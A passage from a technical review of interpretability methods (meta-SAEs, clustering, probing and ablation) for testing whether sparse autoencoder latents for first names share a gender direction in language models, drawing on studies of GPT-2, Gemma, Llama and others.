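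where each m is the direction of a meta-latent, each a is its activation and b is a constant vector.

A latent for "Einstein" activated meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby activated meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. *A is for Absorption* used a different method and also found spelling information in the decoder directions of word-specific latents, which agrees with the first-letter meta-latents here. Some activations are harder to explain, such as a latent for the Android operating system activating a meta-latent for Californian cities, perhaps because of Silicon Valley.

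The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random 768-dimensional vector, so the latents share a good deal of structure. The figure does not measure how much of that structure is meaningful. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

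*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used the same measure to compare SAE designs. For the largest SAEs, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs, but 42% for an architecture with a built-in hierarchy. That fits the contrast between the names-only and shared dictionaries, since less of the shared part remains in the specific latents when general latents hold it.

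#### What a meta-SAE would do with names

A meta-SAE has to describe many decoder directions with few meta-latents, so the directions have to share them, just as names share a latent in a narrow SAE. With two meta-latents for the 100 names, using one for each gender would explain about 22% of the squared length of the decoder directions, while copying two individual names would explain about 6%. With 100 meta-latents, the meta-SAE could copy every name, which would reveal nothing about what the names share.

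The GPT-2 experiment had about 21 latents for every meta-latent. Because the meta-latents also have to cover tens of thousands of other latents, whether gender gets its own would depend on how many name latents the SAE has.

The sparsity limit can also cause shared concepts to be merged with each other. Suppose every name includes a component n for being a first name, so that a name's vector is n + s·g + 2u. A meta-SAE could learn separate meta-latents for n, g and −g, and use two of them for each name. It could instead learn n + g for female names and n − g for male names, and use only one for each name. Both versions reconstruct the shared part equally well, but the merged version is sparser. In the merged version, the gender direction is the difference between the two meta-latents, and no single meta-latent represents gender alone.

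#### Does the model use these parts?

A meta-latent efficiently summarizes a dictionary, but it may not be part of the language model. The strongest evidence that meta-latents are not purely artifacts comes from comparing them with the latents of ordinary SAEs. Leask and colleagues found that many meta-latents closely resembled those in a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on the model's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

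The meta-latents therefore reflect something in the activations. But a small SAE also has to combine concepts to save space, so the two methods could agree because they share a bias. Leask and colleagues say that their methods do not identify the model's true units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist. They recommend choosing an SAE width to suit the task.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) treats shared structure as a flaw to reduce. Levinson trained a meta-SAE and the main SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalized the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. At the best setting, latents fired together less often (average correlation fell by 7.5%) and a language model's descriptions of them became more accurate, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. For example, one latent for the word "too" split into separate latents for the meanings "excessively"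 and "also".

The strongest penalty made both reconstruction and co-firing worse. Levinson explains that it forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data. Gender could be such a structure in name latents. A penalty like this would push the "Mary" and "Sarah" directions apart without necessarily creating a latent for what they share.

### Clustering by direction

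Clustering is another way to find latents that belong together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* to find concepts that need more than one dimension. Their simplest version links any two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treats each connected group as a cluster. They then ran text through the model, kept only one cluster's contribution to each reconstruction, and applied PCA to the results.

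In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained latents for the days of the week. Its reconstructions formed a circle, with the days in calendar order. Reconstructions from other clusters formed circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The circles appeared in the second and third components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the latents fired.

Calendar order is a shared concept that no single day latent represents. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotation and direction, so one correct circle among 1,000 clusters could be luck. Twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million orders, so luck is a very poor explanation for finding both the days and the months in the correct order.

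The researchers also scored the clusters automatically. A two-dimensional pattern scored well if it could not be split into two independent properties or two properties that never occur together. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. This score would probably miss gender, because two groups of names at opposite ends of a line need only one dimension.

To test whether a model uses the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position in the plane found by clustering SAE latents, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. At layer 8, the answer for the new day scored on average 2.01 higher than the original answer, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the SAE plane still gave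 2.32, while the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. At least here, directions from token-specific latents led to structure the model used. GPT-2 Small also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can contain a shared structure without being able to use it for an obvious task.

#### The threshold matters

For names, the threshold determines whether gender separates two clusters or varies within one. Suppose each name has a first-name component two units long, plus the usual gender and identity components. Two names of the same gender then have a cosine of 0.56, and two of different genders 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, female and male names form two clusters, and the difference between the cluster averages gives the gender direction. At 0.3, all the names form one cluster, and PCA within it finds gender. At 0.6, each name forms its own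 cluster. A few names used for both women and men could also link the two groups, because one connection is enough to join them.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead groups decoder directions that lie near the same low-dimensional subspace. Vectors on opposite sides of a gender axis can then be in the same group even if their cosine similarity is negative. However, the study kept only clusters with an estimated dimension of at least three, which would exclude a cluster that varied only along gender.

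Clusters of decoder directions often vary along fewer dimensions than they have latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counted how many principal components explain 80% of the variance in each cluster of more than three latents. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. These ratios are weaker evidence of a shared part than they seem, because perpendicular vectors with nothing in common give ratios between 1.25 and 1.5. The 100 names in the names-only dictionary have a ratio of only 1.33, even though PCA finds their gender easily.

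### Clustering by co-activation

Latents that represent parts of the same concept may also fire together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a graph of related latents to find "feature families", each with a general parent latent that fires often and several more specific children. The SAEs in that paper worked on embeddings of whole scientific abstracts, where many topics are present at once. Latents have much less opportunity to fire together on a single name token, and the names-only dictionary has no parent latent to find.

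Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which latents fire together on individual tokens in language models. They measured the link between two latents as the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, they found a cluster of eight latents that produced a ring of weekdays like the one from decoder clustering. Seven of the latents each fired on one day, and the eighth fired alongside them when the day's token had no space before it. The eighth latent thus linked the other seven, which otherwise respond to different tokens.

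A latent without such a connection can be left out of its cluster. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, another cluster covered the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", whose latent rarely fired together with the other number latents. The researchers trained a probe for number words and compared its direction with the SAE's decoder directions. The latent for "one" had the highest cosine similarity of all, so comparing directions uncovered a relationship that co-activation did not, and the same could happen with names.

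This problem is probably worse in wide SAEs, which matter most here because latents for single names appear mainly in them. Clarke and colleagues found that clusters became smaller and rarer as SAEs got wider.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that co-activation is a better signal than decoder similarity. They studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colors and days, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. SAEs often covered such a concept with many latents, each responding to part of its range. They took the top three latents for each of three concepts and tested which similarity measures grouped the nine latents correctly by concept. Cosines between decoder directions failed, and two measures based on co-activation worked best.

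One of these was the Ising model from physics. After accounting for how often each latent fires and for the other latents, it gives a pair a positive coupling if they tend to fire together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. In principle, it could group name latents because they never fire on the same token, but the data is far too limited for rare names. The "Teresa" and "Julia" latents fire so seldom that, if they were independent, they would fire together about once in 1.2 billion tokens, so never seeing them together in a few million tokens is not evidence that they exclude each other. "Mary" also excludes "follow" and every other word, so exclusion alone would not distinguish names from other words.

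Nine latents is a small sample, and Bhalla and colleagues did find decoder directions useful once they knew which latents belonged together. Projecting activations onto the space spanned by those latents' decoder directions gave the clearest picture of the concept. They still call this kind of recovery a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

### Comparing the methods

The table sets out what each method needs in order to find gender in name latents.

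| Method | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of name latents | Gender is one of the main differences between the names | Gender mixed with origin, frequency or spelling |
| Parallelogram test | The members of each pair differ in little besides gender | Gender obscured by the names' identities |
| Meta-SAE | A few meta-latents can describe many decoder directions | Concepts that only a few latents share, or that merge with others |
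| Clustering by direction | Related latents have similar decoder directions | Gender as a single axis, or any link below the threshold |
| Clustering by co-activation | Related latents fire together, or measurably exclude each other | Latents for rare names that fire on separate tokens |

For names, PCA requires the least, because the researcher already knows which latents to compare. Choosing them is a kind of labeling, since someone has to decide that "Mary" and "Rose" are names. A meta-SAE or a clustering method can search the whole dictionary without that decision, but it may then pick out other properties that the latents share instead of gender.

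Unsupervised methods still need labels at the end, because they don't identify which concept a component or cluster represents. Picking the component that best separates women's names from men's uses labels, so it needs the same held-out names and shuffled labels as the labelled tests.

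## What have experiments on names and gender found?

A test on decoder directions can succeed only if the language model itself encodes the gender of different names along a common direction. Experiments without SAEs suggest that several models do, at least roughly. Experiments with SAEs have mostly measured when latents fire, which reveals much less about their decoder directions.

### A gender direction in four language models

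An and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. To find a gender direction without using names, they first took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and averaged each word's activation vector over 6,000 sentences based on Wikipedia. The first principal component of the differences within the pairs explained 32% to 42% of the variance, depending on the model. If the nine pairs had nothing in common, each component would explain about 11%. With ten pairs of random words in Llama, the first component explained 18%.

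The researchers then used the first component as a gender direction for 470 first names. They put every name into the same Wikipedia sentences, so that its gender could not be inferred from the context, and averaged the resulting vectors for each name. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the names to predict gender labels, using only the dot product of each name's average vector with the gender direction, and tested it on the other 30%. The table compares its accuracy with that of classifiers that used the whole vector or a random direction.

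| Model | Whole vector | Gender direction only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

A direction learned from words such as "she" and "he" also works for names, though less well in Mistral. In OLMo and Phi, it did better than a classifier trained on the whole vector, which probably overfit because it had thousands of dimensions and only about 330 training names.

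None of these accuracies is high, but the task is hard because some of the names are ambiguous and the 50% cutoff still assigns them to one of two groups. Common names with a clear gender are more likely to have their own latents, and they may also be easier to classify.

The direction also reflects degrees of gender. In Llama, a name's position along it had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of people with that name who are female. In Mistral, the correlation was 0.40. The researchers rescaled the shares into ten equal steps because their sample had many more strongly gendered names than ambiguous ones. When they asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the probability of "female" correlated more strongly with the same shares, at 0.87 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. The models can evidently use information about a name's gender that this direction does not capture.

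An and colleagues also compared the direction with the models' behavior. They removed names and pronouns from biographies of people in 28 occupations, inserted each of the 470 names, and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama recognized dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine names. For each occupation, they measured how closely a name's position along the gender direction tracked the probability of the correct answer. This link tended to be stronger in occupations with a larger gender bias, with a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. There were clear exceptions, such as nurses, for whom Llama had a strong bias but a weak link. These correlations don't show whether the direction causes the bias.

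This study didn't use an SAE, so it didn't test any of the three meanings of "recover". It does support the assumption behind all three, that names share a gender direction that an SAE could preserve or lose.

### The same direction for pronouns and jobs

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found a gender direction in GPT-Neo 1.3B by working backwards from the model's output. Let n be a vector that picks out the model's score for "she" minus its score for "he", and suppose that one part of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Then

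n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x

so Wᵀn is the direction in the input that affects the choice between "she" and "he". Repeating this step through several parts of the model gives a direction at an earlier layer. It works exactly for linear parts. Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, are linear if the amount of attention to each token is held fixed. For other parts, the researchers used linear approximations.

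One experiment applied the method to two predictions that follow a first name. The first was the choice between "she" and "he". The second was a job, with the scores for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" counted as positive and those for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" as negative. The experiment traced both predictions back to the name's token along two routes through the model. The cosine between the pronoun direction and the job direction was 0.966 on one route and 0.977 on the other.

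Random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions have absolute cosines of about 0.02, but that is a weak baseline because both directions passed back through the same early attention heads, which could make even unrelated directions more alike. Tracing unrelated word pairs through the same heads would give a fairer comparison.

Other evidence suggests that the direction does represent gender. On 600 prompts with gendered names, the dot product of the name's activation vector with the job direction explained 88% of the variance in the job scores. In about a million tokens of ordinary text, the tokens with the highest dot products were mostly female names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", or their endings, such as the "ine" in "Josephine". An ending can carry information about the whole name, so its high dot product may not be due to spelling. The lowest dot products came mainly from words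 such as "husband", "brother" and "his", rather than male names.

Dunefsky and Cohan did not study SAE latents either, but their direction would be useful for testing decoder directions because it comes from the model's weights and requires no labelled names. If the "Mary" and "John" latents differed along this direction, they would differ in a way that affects the model's choice of pronoun.

### A latent for women in a wide SAE

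One of the 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* was to tell whether a historical figure was male. The researchers used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. They trained a separate probe on each of the most promising latents, which tests the first meaning of "recover", that a single latent represents the concept.

The best latent responded to women, so when it didn't fire, the person was more likely to be male. According to a description generated by a language model, it fires on references to female individuals, especially pronouns and names. It ranked a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order 89.2% of the time (an AUC of 0.892), compared with 50% for guessing. So an SAE can still have a shared latent when it is more than five times as wide as the GPT-2 SAEs in which Neuronpedia lists latents for "female names".

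It probably has gaps, however. Suppose that the latent never fires on men and fires on a share p of the women. A pair in which it fires on neither person is a tie, which counts as half correct, so

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

An AUC of 0.892 then gives a p of 78%, so the latent misses more than a fifth of the women. If it also fired on some men, p would have to be higher to give the same AUC. Feature absorption would produce gaps like these if the missed women's names had their own latents, but the AUC cannot show whether that is the cause.

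The result does not show that the general latent fires on first names themselves, because the probe read the activations at the last token of each prompt, which for a full name usually belongs to the surname. By that token, the model may have combined the first name with what it has learned about the person. For example, an SAE could have a "Marie" latent that fires on Marie Curie's first name and a general latent for women that fires on "Curie".

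A latent can also be narrower than its description. The same SAE has a latent for living rooms that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. A latent for women could similarly depend on English pronouns or on names that are common in English text.

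The study also tested the second meaning, whether probes can read a concept from several latents together. Adding latents improved the AUC on almost all tasks. On two other questions about historical figures, probes on 128 latents came close to a probe on the original activations. For whether the person was American, the best probe on latents had an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.990 for the probe on the original activations. For whether the person was a politician, the AUCs were 0.746 and 0.750. In a broader comparison on 60 tasks, probes on the last token's latents beat the ordinary methods in only about 2% of cases.

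### Name latents in GPT-2 Small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied name latents much more closely. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". Their dataset had 216 names, each a single token. They trained some SAEs on these sentences and others on ordinary web text, using the vectors inside individual attention heads instead of the model's full activation vectors.

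#### Do any latents fire for gender?

The researchers had GPT-4 label the names as male or female. For each latent, they then used an F1 score to measure how well each possible description, such as "the repeated name is female" or "the repeated name is John", matched the inputs on which the latent fired. Of the 26 heads known to take part in the task, only one, in layer 7, had a significant number of gender latents.

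This again tests the first meaning, and it would miss gender in the decoder direction of a name latent. If half of the 216 names are female, a latent that fires only on "Mary" detects just one of the 108 female names. Its F1 score for "female" is about 0.02, however much gender its decoder direction contains. Passing gender on would also do little to help the heads with the task, because the answer depends on which name appears twice.

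#### How the latents divide up the names

Some latents fired on a single name, such as "Ashley". More often, the SAEs seemed to use latents for small, overlapping groups of names and identify each name by a combination of latents. One latent fired on 23 names, including Elijah, Eric, Emily and Elizabeth. About half are mainly women's names and half mainly men's, but 12 begin with E. These names seem to share a latent because of their spelling.

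This arrangement complicates a test on decoder directions. If five latents together identify "Emily", no single latent represents "Emily", and one that also fires on "Eric" may not encode gender. The test would have to use the weighted sum of all five decoder vectors.

Editing experiments also suggest that a name is often spread over several latents. To change the name that GPT-2 predicted, the researchers removed latents and added others from a sentence with a different name. With the best SAEs trained on the task sentences, swapping one latent for another worked nearly as well as editing with vectors built from labelled data. With SAEs trained on web text, they had to change many latents to get a noticeable effect.

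#### A separate vector for gender

Makelov and colleagues also described each name as the sum of a gender vector and a smaller vector for the individual name, much like the shared dictionary in the four-name example. They tested this only in dictionaries they built from labelled data, where it brought no additional benefit.

That result is not evidence against a shared gender direction. In their usual dictionary, the vector for a name such as Mary was

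v_Mary = (average activation on sentences with Mary) − (average activation on all sentences)

The vector for "Mary" already includes any gender component of the name. Splitting the vector into a gender part and a remainder doesn't change their sum, so it cannot improve the reconstruction. It also could not improve results on the editing tests much. Those tests measured whether the model predicted the right name, and replacing the whole name vector also replaces its gender component.

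#### Splitting a property with two values

In the same study, SAEs split another property, the order of the two names, into far more latents than seemed necessary. The name that answers the sentence comes either first or second, but in one head, SAEs trained on the task used ten or more latents for this. None of these latents had a clear meaning. Each fired on a small set of sentences, and the sets hardly overlapped. SAEs with different random starting points or different training data learned similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the whole explanation.

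To explore the cause, Makelov and colleagues built the artificial example that Shi and colleagues describe. The data consists of two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centered on μ and −μ, where μ has length two. The noise around each center has a standard deviation of one in every dimension. Makelov and colleagues compared the best pair of latents, one for each cloud, with 1,000 latents that point towards randomly drawn data points. The 1,000 latents had the lower loss at every penalty strength tested.

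No latent in this larger dictionary represents a whole cloud, but μ can still be recovered from the decoder directions. A random point from the first cloud has a component of about 2 ± 1 along μ and a total length of about 10.2. Its cosine with μ is therefore only about 0.2, but roughly 98% of such points have a positive component along μ. The difference between the two clouds' average decoder directions would closely match the direction of μ. If SAEs split gender in the same way, it could be read from the decoder directions even though no single latent represents it.

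#### Weaker components can go missing

The study also found a possible reason why gender might not get its own latent. The activations of one attention head contained both the name that completes the sentence (the answer) and the repeated name. Across many training settings, the SAEs found latents for up to 85% of the answer names but for no more than 22 of the 216 repeated names, even though the vectors for the answer names were only slightly longer. When the researchers shrank the answer-name component of the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for repeated names, so the gap appears to be at least partly due to the difference in length.

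A sparse autoencoder could miss gender in the same way if the gender component is weaker than the component for the name's identity. But a latent for a name can still represent that name's typical gender, whereas a latent for one of the two names in a sentence cannot also represent the other, because the names vary independently.

### Latents for "Jeff" and "Luis"

A latent for a name may also respond when the name is absent. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) reports an example from a system that resembles an SAE. Its encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A second language model receives a vector built from these concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. An SAE would instead learn to reconstruct the activations.

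The researchers then trained the second model to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its user, holding back all questions about gender and age for testing. In one example, a background instruction indicated that the user was male, and the user asked about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The second model received only the activations from the user's question. The relevant active concepts included ones for the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis", though the question contained neither name. In a matching example with a female user, the relevant concepts were for words such as "gender", "girl" and "she".

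One possible explanation is that the encoders of the "Jeff" and "Luis" concepts respond to a male component that these names share with Llama's representation of the user. The encoder in the names-only dictionary, by contrast, ignores gender.

There are simpler explanations. The encoder always keeps 16 concepts, so a weakly matching name can be included when few other concepts fit. An automated process also writes the descriptions from each concept's strongest examples, so the "Jeff" concept may respond to much more than "Jeff". And this is a single example, chosen as an illustration. A better test would change only the user's stated gender and count how often concepts for men's and women's names become active.

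The whole system tests something close to the second meaning, whether gender can be read from the code. After enough training, it answered the held-back questions on gender and age about as accurately as a similar model that read Llama's full activations. It did poorly when Huang and colleagues replaced its encoder with one from an ordinary SAE and kept that encoder fixed.

Even the successful version does not show that the names share a direction. The second model is a language model that has already learned about names, so unlike a simple probe on the code, it could recognize "Jeff" and infer "male" from the name.

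### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested the third meaning for gender. This would mean finding a gender direction from the decoder directions of some name latents, then checking whether it correctly classifies the names left out.

The name experiment by An and colleagues is the closest to the missing test. Like that test, it takes a gender direction from other words and measures accuracy on new names, but it uses each name's average activation vector instead of a decoder direction. By the reconstruction argument, a name latent's decoder direction should also contain the gender component of that average, unless other latents supply it. The experiment therefore makes a positive result on the missing test plausible but doesn't establish it.

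Among the SAE studies, Makelov and colleagues had most of what the test requires, including latents for individual names and gender labels for all 216 names. They also used labelled data to compute one vector per name without an SAE, which would provide a baseline. But each SAE covered a single attention head, whose vectors have only 64 dimensions. Random directions in 64 dimensions have cosine similarities of about 0.125 in magnitude, so chance matches are much larger than in a full activation vector. An SAE trained on full activations would be better for this test.

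The accuracies for average vectors also indicate how many names a direct test would need. Suppose decoder directions classify new names with a true accuracy of 75%, about the level for Llama. With 20 test names, the directions would reach a convincing score of at least 15 only about 62% of the time, so the test would often miss a real effect. With 100 test names, guessing gets at least 59 right less than 5% of the time, and a classifier with 75% accuracy would almost always do so. About 100 name latents in total would be enough if a researcher split them into groups and tested each group with a direction found from the others.

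## Does the model use the shared direction?

A successful test on decoder directions would show that the name latents encode gender in a common form, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the output changes.

### Why a readable concept may have no effect

Later parts of a model respond to some directions in the activations and ignore others. Suppose the choice between "she" and "he" depends on a dot product r·x, where r is a fixed vector of weights. In the four-name example, this is

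r·x = s·(r·g) + 2·(r·u)

If r is at right angles to g, changing the gender component has no effect on the pronoun, even though a probe can read gender from it perfectly. The model might use the component for some other task, or the component might be a by-product of training, since names of the same gender tend to appear in similar sentences.

Tiwari and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their truthfulness experiment on Gemma 2 9B. They ranked latents by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the model's true-or-false answer. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 latents that were high in both rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that were high only in the probe ranking changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it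 on 1%. Yet removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the latents high in both rankings.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an even sharper split in Llama 3.2 1B, where, for each of four concepts, removing the features that contributed only to the probe changed none of the model's outputs. A gender probe could likewise align well with name latents that barely affect the model's pronouns.

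### Removing gender from the name latents

A direct test is to remove the candidate gender direction from every name latent and see whether the model still predicts the right pronoun. The prompts need to end just before a pronoun. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses sentences such as "After the long meeting, Amy said that" and pairs each one with a version that has a name of the other gender, such as "Ronald". *APP* (2025) describes a similar task and its usual measure, the model's score for the correct pronoun minus its score for the wrong one.

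Let ĝ be a gender direction of length one, found from training names that do not appear in the prompts. At the name's token, the researcher replaces the activation vector x with

x′ = x − Σ fᵢ(x)·(dᵢ·ĝ)·ĝ

where the sum covers only the name latents. This has the same effect as projecting ĝ out of their decoder directions, and it leaves the other latents and the reconstruction error alone. In the names-only dictionary, "Mary" changes from g + 2u_Mary to 2u_Mary. Cho and colleagues removed whole latents, which would take away the name's identity as well. The experiment on the "short" latent, which isolated its small S component, is a closer precedent.

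#### A fair control

Projecting out a random direction is a weak control because it barely changes the vector, so almost any meaningful direction would have a larger effect. In 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 0.13% of a vector's squared length on average, compared with 20% for gender in the names-only dictionary.

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the gender component would be a fairer control. *Refit the Probe* used a similar control, choosing random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe direction. Using a direction for another property of names, such as their origin, would be stricter still, because it would show whether the pronoun depends on gender in particular.

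#### Removing one direction may not remove the concept

Gender might still matter even if the pronoun scores do not change. Other latents might supply it, which the researcher can check by removing ĝ from the whole activation vector. In a late layer, the model may already have copied the gender to later tokens, as Gemma 2 2B did with first letters.

The model may also encode gender along more than one direction. *Refit the Probe* describes a simple model that stores the same yes-or-no value in two coordinates, and a probe that reads only one of them. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the value from the other coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if the model itself uses the deleted coordinate, and doesn't change if it uses the other one. Neither result shows whether the model needs the value, because the remaining coordinate still contains it.

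In the study, a probe refitted after the ablation did as well as the original in one small model trained on an artificial task (0.988 versus 0.987). The researcher then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction until linear probes could no longer beat chance. Removing all of these directions together reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

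For names, the refitted probe has to be scored on names it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it could keep fitting the training names long after any shared gender component was gone. Repeating the removal would then delete much of each name's identity and could damage the model for reasons unrelated to gender.

#### Putting gender back

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the approach of removing a property from a model's activations and measuring the change in its behavior. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the method's four checks. The property must be present before removal, removing it must worsen the model's predictions, removing the same amount of random information must worsen them less, and restoring the property must bring performance back close to its original level.

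This last check is especially useful for testing a shared direction. After removing each name's own gender component, a researcher could add the same amount of ĝ to every female name and subtract it from every male name. If the model then uses the correct pronouns again, one direction is enough for all the names. Reversing the signs should make the model write "he" after "Mary".

*Beyond Components* (2025) almost completely reversed a model's choices between "he" and "she" without using an SAE. It replaced the values along gender-associated directions inside the model's components with their averages for the opposite gender, then amplified the result. At least some gender directions therefore affect pronouns, although the amplification may have pushed the activations beyond their normal range.

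The effect may also differ between female and male names. *Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, traced how Gemma 2 2B continues "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Gender features supplied 73.8% of the measured support for "woman" but only 28.8% of the support for "man". Slightly suppressing the female features changed "woman" to "man", while much stronger suppression of the male features did not produce a female noun. The author suggests that the model treats male as the default. If so, removing ĝ from "John" might change nothing, which is a good reason to report the results for female and male names separately. This evidence is only suggestive, because the post tested just two prompts and the author was unsure about the measure.

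### What do later components read?

The projection test measures the combined effect of everything after the name. Another test checks whether individual later components, such as neurons or latents in a later layer, respond to what the names share or to one particular name. The table shows the dot products of three possible weight vectors r with the four names' activation vectors.

| Weights r | Mary | Sarah | John | David |
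|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction, g | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mary's identity direction, u_Mary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder direction of the "Mary" latent | 2.24 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All three components respond to "Mary", so a strong connection from the "Mary" latent to a later component does not show what that component reads. To find out, a researcher can compute r·d for every name latent and check whether the results follow gender, including for names that were not used to choose the component.

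A commenter on Dooms and Wilhelm's work on token vectors argued that if all number tokens had exactly the same direction, a later component that seemed to read the direction for "9" would be reading "number", since it would respond equally to every other number. Dooms and Wilhelm had mentioned hearing that researchers studying how models complete sentences about Mary and John were disappointed to find a "Mary" latent. By the commenter's reasoning, such a latent could be more informative than its label suggests if later components read the part it shares with other names.

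Names are a less extreme case than these hypothetical numbers. In the table, the component aligned with the "Mary" latent responds to "Sarah" 20% as strongly as to "Mary", because the cosine between the two names is 0.2. With a cosine of 1, the responses would be equal. Real token vectors for variants of one word have a cosine near 1. In the lookup table that Dooms and Wilhelm trained, the median token vector had a cosine of 0.89 with its closest match, and the vectors for variants such as "The" with and without a preceding space were similar.

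The weights are only preliminary evidence, because other layers may transform the vector before it reaches the component. A researcher could confirm the result by removing ĝ from only that component's input and checking whether the component's response changes in the same way for names of the same gender. Dunefsky and Cohan's gender direction for GPT-Neo already takes some of these layers into account.

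A single component may also be only part of the explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traced how a model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and found that the two largest contributions came through different pathways. A graph of 150 small parts of the model's weights accounted for much of the prediction. However, a stress test lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, which indicates that the graph missed something. If names work the same way, one pathway could read a shared gender direction while another responds to individual names.

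### Similar directions can have different effects

How similar two latents are depends on what a researcher compares. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the latents' decoder directions.
- Activation similarity is high if the latents tend to fire on the same inputs, with similar relative strength. It is zero if they never fire together.
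- Causal similarity compares the changes in the model's output when a researcher removes each latent in turn.

Decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely. For example, one latent could fire when a concept is weak and another when it is strong, so they would have the same decoder direction but never fire together. Two latents can also have orthogonal decoder directions but always fire together.

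If the later layers act as a fixed linear map J, the three measures are related by

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(J·d₁, J·d₂)

The "Mary" and "Sarah" latents fire on different tokens, so their activation similarity is zero. Their causal similarity is therefore also zero, even if both raise the score for "she" by the same amount. A study of names should leave out the activation term and compare the effects J·d, with each effect measured on sentences that contain that latent's name.

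Suvorikova and colleagues also show that orthogonal decoder directions can have the same effect on the output. Suppose name vectors contain no gender component, only identity directions. A later component with the weights

r = u_Mary + u_Sarah − u_John − u_David

would still respond positively to the two female names and negatively to the two male ones. The model would then use gender, but the association would be in the later weights, like entries in a lookup table. A test on decoder directions would fail on new names, and rightly so, because the name latents would have no shared direction. That failure would not mean that the model ignores the names' gender.

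A high cosine between two name latents also doesn't guarantee that the model treats the names alike. Let n and g be orthogonal unit vectors, where n is a component that all first names share and g represents gender. Suppose that the "Mary" direction is proportional to n + 0.1g and the "John" direction to n − 0.1g. Their cosine is 0.98, but if the pronoun depends only on g, the two directions have opposite effects on it. A small gender component can therefore matter more than a large component that later layers don't use.

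These are mathematical constructions, and the paper does not measure how often such pairs occur in trained SAEs. Its experiments compare SAEs by activation similarity. The constructions still show that we cannot tell from decoder directions alone whether a model uses a concept, however well a classifier separates those directions.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

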